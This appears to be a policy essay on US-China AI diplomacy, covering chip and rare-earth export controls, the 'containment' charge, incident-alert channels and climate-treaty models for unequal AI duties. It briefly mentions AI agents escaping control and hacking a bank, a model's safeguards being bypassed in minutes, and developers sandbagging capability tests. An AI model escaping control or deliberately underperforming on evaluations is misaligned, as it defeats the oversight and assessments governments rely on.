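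AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. On the mainland, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. Bloomberg published *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) on 18 November.

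The chips in Hong Kong were very valuable to Chinese AI. If each ran at 40 per cent of its top speed, 600,000 of them could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under four weeks. Beijing was holding them back even though Chinese developers were short of compute. It gave this guidance quietly, and most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources, so officials probably weren't trying to impress foreigners. In Jervis's terms, the guidance looks more like an index than a signal.

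China's refusal of an older American chip is strong evidence that Chinese officials fear dependence on the United States. A government that thought American controls were only about weapons, or were likely to go away, would have had less reason to refuse. But officials also wanted to give domestic chipmakers customers, and any government with a young chip industry might want the same. The refusal might even be a bargaining move, meant to show Washington that it won't get concessions by offering an older chip.

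The refusal is awkward for the development-rights claim. Chinese officials object that American controls hold back China's growth, yet they were also denying useful chips to Chinese companies. The two positions are logically compatible, since a country may want the freedom to buy something and still decide not to buy it. But Beijing evidently ranks self-reliance above the fastest possible growth in AI. It has not shut Nvidia out altogether. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price.

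### Rare earths and China's own export controls

Rare earths show how China behaves when other countries depend on it. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of these 17 metals. Since April 2025 it has required exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven of them, including the dysprosium and terbium in the strong magnets of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

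On 9 October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. MOFCOM (2025) defended the measures as legitimate and said the metals have "important uses" in the military field. In the same month it accused the United States of abusing export controls and applying American law abroad, although China had just adopted its own controls that applied abroad and justified them in the same way as the United States.

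In November 2026 China extended its one-year suspension of the October rules to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in place. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has also suspended, until 27 January, a general ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use, but that its ban on sales to American military users still applies.

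China's rare-earth rules could be defended as retaliation for American tariffs and blacklisting, since a country might truly oppose export controls and still use its own to press another country to drop theirs. That defense is weaker for China's restrictions on Japan. In February 2026 China put 20 Japanese entities on a restricted list and another 20 on a watch list, to curb what MOFCOM (2026) called Japan's "remilitarization".

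It works even less well for AI. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, or with certain world-leading abilities, according to Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. It would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. The commerce ministry cited national security, misuse and human control. As Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) had explained in July, Beijing knew that Washington was helping to control access to dangerous American models and wanted a similar power. (Washington later lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.)

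The draft is milder than the American chip rules. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and technology already public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). State-linked media soon said that DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad, as Stan reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November, so the final rules could differ.

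In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese experts told Global Times that the change came because China, which once relied on importing technology, now exports it as well and must stop core technology from leaking out. American officials could say the same about chips. China's conduct is therefore strong evidence against the idea that its officials hold, as a general principle, that security can't justify withholding technology. They could still sincerely believe that China is being contained, since officials who expect a rival to use its supplies as a weapon have every reason to prepare their own.

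### China's rules for its own companies

China has regulated its AI companies by law since 2023, which shows that its leaders don't see all AI rules as an obstacle to development. But those rules mainly serve political control. The final 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to comply with China's information controls only for output the public could see, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. Officials had narrowed the draft, partly because strict enforcement might hurt business.

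The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, depending on how leaders judge the country's technological and economic position. If so, leaders may be more willing to regulate AI tightly when they think China is strong, and less likely to keep their promises of control when they think it is behind.

Chinese regulators and laboratories do much less about the danger of losing control of AI than Xi's speeches suggest. Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to the Shanghai collection, reports that regulators still concentrate on information security and content, and that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter. Several people Graylin met argued that American chip controls make this worse, because laboratories short of compute test less thoroughly. That is plausible, but Beijing was also withholding some of the compute they lacked.

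Seventeen Chinese companies have also endorsed a set of voluntary AI Safety Commitments, according to a newsletter reproduced by Longterm Wiki. However, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them. It also found patchy compliance worldwide, so this doesn't sharply separate Chinese companies from Western ones. China Media Project reports getting past a model's safeguards in five minutes, while some models in British government tests took up to seven hours. The British tests didn't name the models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

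China's AI safety institutions are developing faster than its rules. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in February 2025 Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published test results for Chinese and foreign models and a framework for managing frontier risks. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Shanghai collection, regards the laboratory as perhaps China's most capable evaluator, but finds little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release. A law giving it that power would tie the government's hands in Fearon's sense, and would be a much better sign of sincerity than further speeches.

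### How analysts judge China

The more hopeful analysts focus mostly on the safety promises. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official and scientific statements as signs of real concern. It includes Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who warned the UN Security Council of the risk of human extinction and signed the 2023 call for a pause. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has a reason to look for Chinese partners. Triolo, who is not campaigning for a halt, called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and thinks foreigners should take China's safety community seriously.

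Sceptics focus more on what the government gains. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that China's proposals for global governance put sovereignty and state control first and do not commit to certain rights. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the Communist Party's political goals constrain what companies and scientists can do, whatever they believe about catastrophic risk.

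Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained "tied up in geopolitical competition". Graylin thinks the sceptics are "right about motive but wrong about consequence". On this view, a deal that requires Beijing to give up little can still be worth making if it gives each side a new way to check on the other.

Hopeful and sceptical observers disagree partly because they are judging different claims. Chinese officials very probably do believe that the United States wants to hold China back. They have given up chips because of that belief, and American policy has given them evidence for it. Their appeal to every country's equal right to technology looks more like a bargaining position, since they set it aside when China is the supplier. Some scientists and officials are probably sincere in their concern about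 losing control of AI, but the government has not yet given up much because of it. Promises of access will therefore probably reassure Beijing less than terms that Washington could not later change alone.

### Developing countries that take help from both sides

Few other countries leave enough evidence for all five comparisons. Many accept AI training and investment from both powers. Indonesia, for example, signed the WAICO agreement in 2026, two years after Microsoft promised to invest $1.7 billion there and train 840,000 people in AI skills. These governments say they lack chips, skills and money. A sincere government in that position would accept help from anyone, but so would an opportunistic one, which means that accepting help from both powers does little to distinguish them (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

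Governments' requests in different forums are slightly more informative. More than 1,500 organisations and governments made submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups put safety first, while governments put capacity-building first. Governments had also asked for capacity-building through BRICS and the Group of 77, and India kept asking for it after its access to chips had improved. This consistency suggests a settled priority, though governments that hope for funds have an obvious reason to keep asking.

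Indonesia's nickel is also a small parallel to China's rare earths. Indonesia is the world's largest nickel producer, and in 2020 it banned exports of raw ore so that foreign companies would build smelters there, defending the ban as a way to develop its own industry. The ban is consistent with the claim that poor countries may choose their own economic policies, but not with a general rule that countries with scarce resources must share them. If Indonesia ever led in some part of AI, it would probably want to keep the benefits at home too.

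## How the containment charge shapes negotiations

Negotiators have to deal with the containment charge whether or not the officials who make it believe it. A government that has publicly said limits on AI would keep it behind will prefer to discuss those limits in some forums over others, ask for something in return for accepting them, and find it hard to sign a text that contains certain words. Political scientists call a description that shapes a debate this way a frame. The results of several rounds of talks between governments since 2023 give some idea of how much this frame has held back negotiations on AI.

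### How the charge can limit a deal

The charge gives states that trail in AI a reason to prefer the United Nations to smaller meetings. Developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly, so they can vote down a text they regard as containment. When the UN launched its Global Dialogue in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" and wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025).

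But Beijing is also willing to discuss AI outside the UN. On 28 September 2026, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry stressed the UN's central role and, in the same answer, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through a bilateral AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). The choice of venue would matter more if China and the United States agreed on a limit and then needed all other countries to adopt it.

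Suspicion also makes an agreement harder to reach. Suppose an agreed limit is worth 10 units to Washington, and Beijing loses 4 by accepting it. Any compensation worth between 4 and 10 would leave both better off. If Beijing also fears that the limit would fix China in second place, and counts that as a further loss of 5, the compensation has to be worth at least 9, which leaves a much narrower range for a deal. If Beijing counts it as a loss of 7, no deal is possible, because the compensation would have to be worth at least 11, more than the limit is worth to Washington.

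Beijing most wants chips as compensation for accepting limits on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) lists looser chip controls among Xi's top requests for the September summit in Washington. An exchange would be easy to arrange, because the same officials handle both AI and trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI during trade consultations in New York on 20 September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). However, chips are awkward compensation for a limit on AI, since they would help China build the systems that the limit is supposed to restrain. Washington could more easily give the training, money and infrastructure that developing countries ask for.

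A limit would also need inspection, and inspection can look like spying. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value AI safety talks for the insight they offer into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If talks offer such insight, a count of China's chips would offer far more. Inspectors might learn how many chips smugglers had brought in and how many Huawei could make, and Washington could use both figures to tighten its controls. American companies that accuse Chinese developers of copying their models would have similar worries about Chinese inspectors. The problem may not be permanent, since Soviet officials rejected inspections on their territory as espionage for decades before accepting them in a 1987 missile treaty. China and the United States don't appear to have reached the subject in their AI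 talks, so this obstacle remains hypothetical.

China's leaders could probably concede with less political damage at home than the state press suggests. The Global Times attacked Amodei's slowdown on 13 September 2026, yet by 26 September China had agreed to an AI dialogue with Washington. Xi faces no election, and the Communist Party controls the newspapers that would have to change their line. An American president who accepted a limit could not silence opponents who said it let China catch up, and would have to answer them.

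The containment charge may also keep words such as "limit" and "pause" out of joint texts. Governments have instead agreed on "risks", "incidents" and "human control", terms they can endorse without slowing AI development. But the United States has its own reasons to avoid words that imply regulation, so the containment charge alone can't explain their absence. Countries besides China now also object to safety measures as a form of containment. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reports.

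### Bletchley and Geneva

China signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, about two weeks after Washington tightened its chip controls. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the meeting that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. China still accepted the declaration's warning about catastrophic harm. It could make its complaint and join a safety text at the same meeting, at least when the text required nothing of it.

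The next day's agreement on testing models before release came closer to restraint than the declaration did. Britain had reserved that session for like-minded governments, so China can hardly be blamed for its absence from the agreement. China's exclusion also gave its officials an example of the closed groups they complain about.

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in California the previous November. Washington sent technology specialists to talk about risk, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese side was led by Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States as a whole.

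The two governments published separate accounts and no joint statement. The White House described the talks as candid and constructive, and said American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese account was also partly positive, but recorded a "stern" protest against American restrictions on China's AI. The Biden administration raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods on the day of the talks.

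The Geneva talks fit the containment explanation better than any other round. China mainly complained about chips, the United States wouldn't negotiate over them, and the two governments held no second round while Biden was president. But neither side is known to have proposed a limit on frontier AI for the other to refuse. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment concerned AI but required neither country to give up chips or train smaller models.

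### Paris and the United Nations

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China, India and about 60 other signatories endorsed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States, now the main holdout, refused to sign. The declaration's first priority was wider access to AI to reduce digital divides, so states trailing in AI had got their concerns into the text. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against excessive regulation. Britain also refused to sign, saying the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and included too little on national security.

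American officials objected to the Paris declaration even though it contained no cap or mandatory test. Its emphasis on access may have made it less attractive to them, but Vance's speech suggests that a text about safety would have done no better.

The UN resolution of August 2025 that set up the Global Dialogue also created a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel has two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Each year it must summarise research on AI in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can therefore publish evidence that a kind of model is dangerous, but it can't recommend a ban. The resolution excludes military AI, as resolution 78/311 did.

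The Dialogue's subjects include gaps in capacity, trustworthy systems, human oversight and open-source models, but not training caps. Developing countries gained a forum where they hold the majority and an agenda that reflects what they ask for, but the body has no power over the companies that train frontier models. They did not have to give up much for this result, since the United States also opposed a stronger body. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

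### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the Beijing summit in May, they agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, according to Chow. China's commerce ministry called the September discussions in New York the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although officials had met in Geneva two years earlier. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

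Trump was less enthusiastic in public. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before receiving Xi at the White House, he wrote that AI should stay "exactly where it is" and claimed that this was China's position too. Xi said during the visit that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described these as the first comments the two leaders had made together on warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

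At the end of the visit, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes their texts side by side. The table compares the two texts and adds what Trump and the Chinese government reported after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
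| Name of the dialogue, September | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| AI safety, November | Trump, on television: "minimum guardrails" | Coordination against safety risks; AI always under human control |

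The two governments apparently found it easier to agree on a channel for talks than on a name for the technology. Their September texts differ only in that name and a preposition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

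The November accounts differ more. Trump told NBC that the leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for coordination but doesn't mention guardrails, the new dialogue or the American rule on rented chips from three days earlier. It would be safer to treat the guardrails as Trump's account than as an agreement.

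Chinese officials did not let their complaints stop the summit with the United States. On 16 November, a reporter asked whether an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains would affect the summit. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles in AI, and that the two governments were in contact about the summit, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

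It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026) reports that on 8 October Mao referred a question about its date and the participants' rank to another department. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later the talks were still due. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round since then. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

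### Safety cooperation without chips

Lizzi Lee's question about Amodei's plan, what safety cooperation looks like while one side is denying the other compute, also applies to these talks. Bessent's list is a partial answer. Officials can exchange testing methods, promise to keep humans in charge and warn each other of accidents without sending American chips to China.

A government can share a test's instructions at almost no cost, but thorough testing of a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, and Chinese laboratories that lack chips have a reason to use the ones they have for training. Washington could offer chips for safety work only, but the same hardware can train models, so it would have to check that nobody used them that way. It could instead host the tests in an American data centre, but a Chinese developer with a closed model would then have to hand over its weights or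 let American staff watch how the model performed. Cooperation on testing could still cover published methods and open-weight models, which foreigners can examine without permission.

An agreed limit is much harder to combine with denial, because China would face both the limit and the export controls, while the United States would face only the limit. Beijing might still accept if it thought the danger was serious enough. But its negotiators would ask why China should promise not to build something that Washington was already trying to stop it from building. American negotiators would need to offer some change in the controls or explain what else China would gain.

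### Washington's refusal as the tighter constraint

The containment charge can't explain why the United States, the leading power, rejects limits. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that AI's harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked for coordination the same day. In September, Trump had cited American leadership as his reason for not wanting more guardrails.

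At the end of 2026, the American refusal to accept global rules is a bigger obstacle to an agreed limit on AI than China's containment charge. If Chinese officials withdrew the charge, the Trump administration would still oppose global rules, and there would still be no limit. If Trump proposed a cap that applied equally to both countries, Beijing would have to decide whether it objected to caps or only to chip controls. Beijing might reject the cap, but the two countries would have a proposal to negotiate over.

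Xi risks little by asking for coordination while Washington is unlikely to propose demanding limits, so his requests are weak evidence that China would accept one. Roytburg notes that Xi's language let Beijing appear responsible. Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI alone might reflect something Chinese officials said in private, though Trump had an obvious interest in making it.

American policy is also less fixed than it sounds in speeches. Trump opposed global rules and spoke favourably of minimum guardrails on the same day, so the United States might accept a narrow agreement with China even though it would not accept a UN rule. Its refusal to accept global rules is also more recent than the dispute over containment. In 2024 the Biden administration was willing to discuss frontier risks, but it would not negotiate over chip controls and did not propose a cap. The containment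 charge probably did more damage in Geneva than in Shenzhen, because in Geneva it divided two governments that both wanted to talk about safety.

### Why incident alerts came before limits

Despite the containment charge, governments have agreed on human control of nuclear decisions, a scientific panel, an incident channel and a warning about catastrophic harm. These measures are hard to call containment because none of them would slow a Chinese or American laboratory.

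An alert channel is useful even to governments that expect to keep competing. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape its control and break into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt warning could prevent that, which would help both sides whichever country had the better models. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

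Cheating is also less of a problem with alerts than with limits. A country that secretly broke a training cap could gain a lasting lead, so the other would want inspectors before it signed. Failing to report an accident would leave the rival no better protected than before the agreement, but it wouldn't give the cheater a better model. In the earlier bargaining example, Beijing gives up almost nothing by agreeing to an alert channel, so Washington doesn't need to offer chips in return. A report about an escaped model could still reveal what the model can do or embarrass the company that made it.

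Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, and the Cold War followed a similar order. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and first agreed to limit long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. Amodei proposed a different order to the Security Council in September 2026. He wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and then build a global alert system.

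The United States and China have not yet explained how the channel will work. Public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and Berkowitz found no definition of the incidents that would count. The channel would also work only if both sides answered it. China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

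## Unequal duties in climate treaties as a model for AI

A country would give up much more by accepting a limit on frontier AI than by joining an alert channel, and a state that suspects the limit is meant to contain it would ask why it should accept the same limit as a country that is ahead of it in AI.

Governments faced a similar objection over greenhouse gases and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They responded with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states have duties but those that are richer and more responsible for the harm have heavier ones. Developing countries also negotiate on climate through the Group of 77, so their diplomats know the model well.

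### The principle and its lists

Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) justifies unequal duties on the grounds that developed countries put more pressure on the environment and have more technology and money. The United States accepted the declaration but stated for the record that it read Principle 7 as creating no liability for itself and no lighter duties for developing countries.

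The United Nations (1992) climate convention, opened for signature at the same conference, uses the principle as a guide to action. Under Article 3.1, countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries "should take the lead".

This meant three levels of duty. Every party had to count its emissions and adopt programmes to limit climate change. The 35 industrialised and former communist countries in Annex I, along with the European Economic Community, also had to limit their emissions and aim to return them to 1990 levels. The richer parties among them, listed in Annex II, also had to pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of developing countries' climate measures, such as the extra cost of a clean power station over the dirty one a country would otherwise have built. Article 4.7 made developing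 countries' efforts depend on this help, much as the Group of 77 now makes AI safety depend on "concrete support".

The convention also contains a partial answer to the containment charge. Under Article 3.5, measures against climate change, including those a country takes alone, should not be a "disguised restriction on international trade". An AI treaty could include the same clause, though the American chip controls would immediately test it.

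### Kyoto, the Senate and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding targets for the countries on the first list, Annex I. They agreed to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries took on no new targets, as governments had decided in Berlin two years earlier.

The US Senate had rejected such terms five months before Kyoto. On 25 July 1997 it adopted a non-binding resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), by 95 votes to 0 (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*). Senators said the United States should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or one that bound the Annex I countries without also binding developing countries to "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. They named China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea among the exempt. They expected developing countries'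 emissions to pass those of the rich countries as early as 2015, called the exemption "environmentally flawed", and feared that the United States would lose jobs and trade.

The Senate didn't demand equal cuts, and a looser target for China over the same years would have met its first condition. But Kyoto contained no such target. The Clinton administration signed the protocol and never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001, so the United States, then the largest emitter, never took part.

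Countries failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in 2009. In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced national climate goals, which the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies calls a turning point. They restated the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" but added the words "in light of different national circumstances", which allowed duties to vary by country without a fixed list.

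Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, reports on it and submits a new one every five years. Article 4 keeps a milder form of the old division. Developed countries "should" lead with cuts across their whole economies, and the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards the same kind of target over time. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on what the Global South could do about catastrophic AI risk, presents this wording as a gain for countries such as India that had campaigned on equity. A draft had said "shall", but US negotiators insisted on "should" because a binding duty might have needed the Senate's consent.

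Letting countries choose their own duties brought almost all of them into the Paris Agreement, but it did not keep the United States in, which left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

### A list that did not change

In 1992 the United States emitted about twice as much carbon dioxide as China. In 2026 China emits almost two and a half times as much as the United States, yet it has never joined Annex I.

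| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in 1992, tonnes | 5.1 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Carbon dioxide in 2026 (projected), tonnes | about 5.0 billion | about 12.2 billion |
| Total from 1850 to 2023, tonnes | 532 billion | 312 billion |
| That total per person alive in 2024, tonnes | 1,570 | 227 |
| In Annex I | Yes | No |

The 1992 figures, from the U.S. Department of Energy, cover only energy use, so they are not strictly comparable with the later ones. The 2026 figures are national shares multiplied by the world total in the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The American share, 13 per cent, comes from *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

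China stayed off the Annex I list because the convention lets governments amend it only "with the approval of the Party concerned", and a country has little reason to approve heavier duties for itself. But China's case for staying off is stronger when judged by historical emissions than by annual ones, and past emissions still cause warming because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *China’s emissions have now caused more global warming than EU*, think China may never overtake the United States in historical emissions. The case for the original list as a whole is weakening faster. By their figures, Annex I countries had produced 61 per cent of all historical emissions by 1992 and 52 per cent by 2024, and they expect developing countries to account for the majority by about 2030.

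The lists still affect who pays. At the Baku climate conference in November 2024, one draft would have divided the bill among developed countries by their past emissions. Another would have charged any country that was among the ten largest historical emitters and had a high enough income per person. Evans and Viisainen read this as requiring China to pay. Governments adopted neither draft and instead set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and a looser aim of $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. Minutes after the adoption, India's delegate rejected the sum as far too small.

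China said in Baku that it would provide climate finance only voluntarily. European governments object that the 23 countries with a formal duty to pay caused less than 40 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions since 1850, according to Beynon, Wickstead and Veale. China Kennisnetwerk (2025), a Dutch research network, advises the Netherlands and the European Union to look for other ways to raise the money. China's status as a developing country isn't wholly fixed. In September 2025 China said it would stop seeking new special treatment on that basis at the World Trade Organization, though it still calls itself a developing country.

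### Why the ozone treaty did better

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. It also gave developing countries lighter duties by letting them delay each limit by ten years, as long as they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person per year. A country that exceeded this threshold could lose the delay whether or not it agreed.

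China and India at first stayed out. If each had consumed just under the threshold, together they would have used more than 500,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world production at the time, so the treaty could have failed without them. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after rich countries had agreed in London to create a Multilateral Fund. The fund paid the extra cost of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a safer coolant. Developed and developing countries each hold seven of the fourteen seats on its executive committee, so neither group can outvote the other.

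Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries stopped making CFCs for most uses by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the protocol has 197 parties and that none has ever used its exit clause.

The ozone problem was also easier to solve than climate change. A few dozen companies made the chemicals, and the largest of them could sell the substitutes. The US government had calculated that preventing skin cancers among Americans justified the cost of a phase-out, so it had reason to act even if other countries were slow. Treaty members also refused to trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive.

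The design also helped, because every country had to reach the same end point and the delay affected only the deadline. Kyoto's exemption had no end date, which is largely what the Senate had complained about.

### Who would have the heavier duties in AI?

An AI agreement on these lines would need a way to decide which countries have the heavier duties. The closest equivalent of historical emissions is the total computing power a country's developers have used for training, which would put the United States first and China a distant second. But past emissions stay in the atmosphere, while a model from 2023 that nobody uses adds almost nothing to the danger in 2026, so blame is a weaker basis for unequal duties in AI than in climate. Ability is a stronger basis, because the states with the best developers and most chips are also the ones that can test models and pay for safety.

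Income per person is easy to measure but is a poor basis for assigning AI duties. It would put heavy duties on Norway, which has no frontier developer, and light ones on India. China is close to the World Bank's threshold for high-income countries, so its status could depend on the exchange rate.

Assigning duties by current capability would put the heavier ones on the United States and China, where most of the danger lies. A simple measure of capability would be the size of training runs. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a possible international threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with evidence of unusual ability, and notes that a Chinese standards framework has a special tier near the same level. The evidence of ability is needed because a model such as Kimi K2 Thinking can come close to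 the leading models with a training run far below that threshold. However, a developer that wanted lighter duties could deliberately make its model do badly on capability tests.

The climate lists show the risk of letting countries veto their own reclassification, whatever measure is used. A rule that reassessed countries each year from published results would avoid this problem and make "developing country" a less important category. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, already divide developing countries by AI capability. Their examples of one type include Pacific and Caribbean island states, which have little in common with China in AI.

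American politicians would almost certainly repeat the Senate's 1997 objection if an agreement bound American laboratories but exempted Chinese ones. The objection would be easier to meet for AI than it was for climate, because nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China. If both countries accepted scheduled limits in the same period, lighter duties for Kenya or Indonesia would cost American companies very little.

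### Delays and payments

A ten-year grace period would make no sense for China, which trails the United States by months. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers had a grace period longer than their lag, Chinese developers would take the lead, unless their progress depended on American models. China's grace period would have to end when its developers reached a set level of capability instead of on a set date, which is the idea behind leader-first restraint.

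An AI treaty could give countries without frontier developers more time to meet duties that need trained staff, such as reporting large chip purchases, inspecting data centres and testing AI products. This would address the Group of 77's fear of standards that its members can't implement, without letting anyone build a more dangerous model.

Some of the payments would be easy to define. A fund could cover the extra cost of inspections, security against theft and safety tests, just as the ozone fund covered new factory equipment. It could also buy computing power for uses below the limit. Indian projects pay 70 US cents per hour for a GPU. At that price, $100 million a year would keep about 16,000 GPUs running continuously, less than half of India's shared pool. India subsidises the price, so the real cost would be higher.

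Compensation for growth that a country gave up would be much harder to calculate, because a weaker model can't do everything a stronger one can, whereas a refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold. The nearest substitute is cheap access to the leader's models, but the American order of June 2026 showed that this access can end without warning. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, treats economic growth and technological self-determination as separate reasons for sharing AI's benefits. Access to a foreign model supports growth but does little for self-determination, which requires chips and skills at home.

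### Proposals for AI

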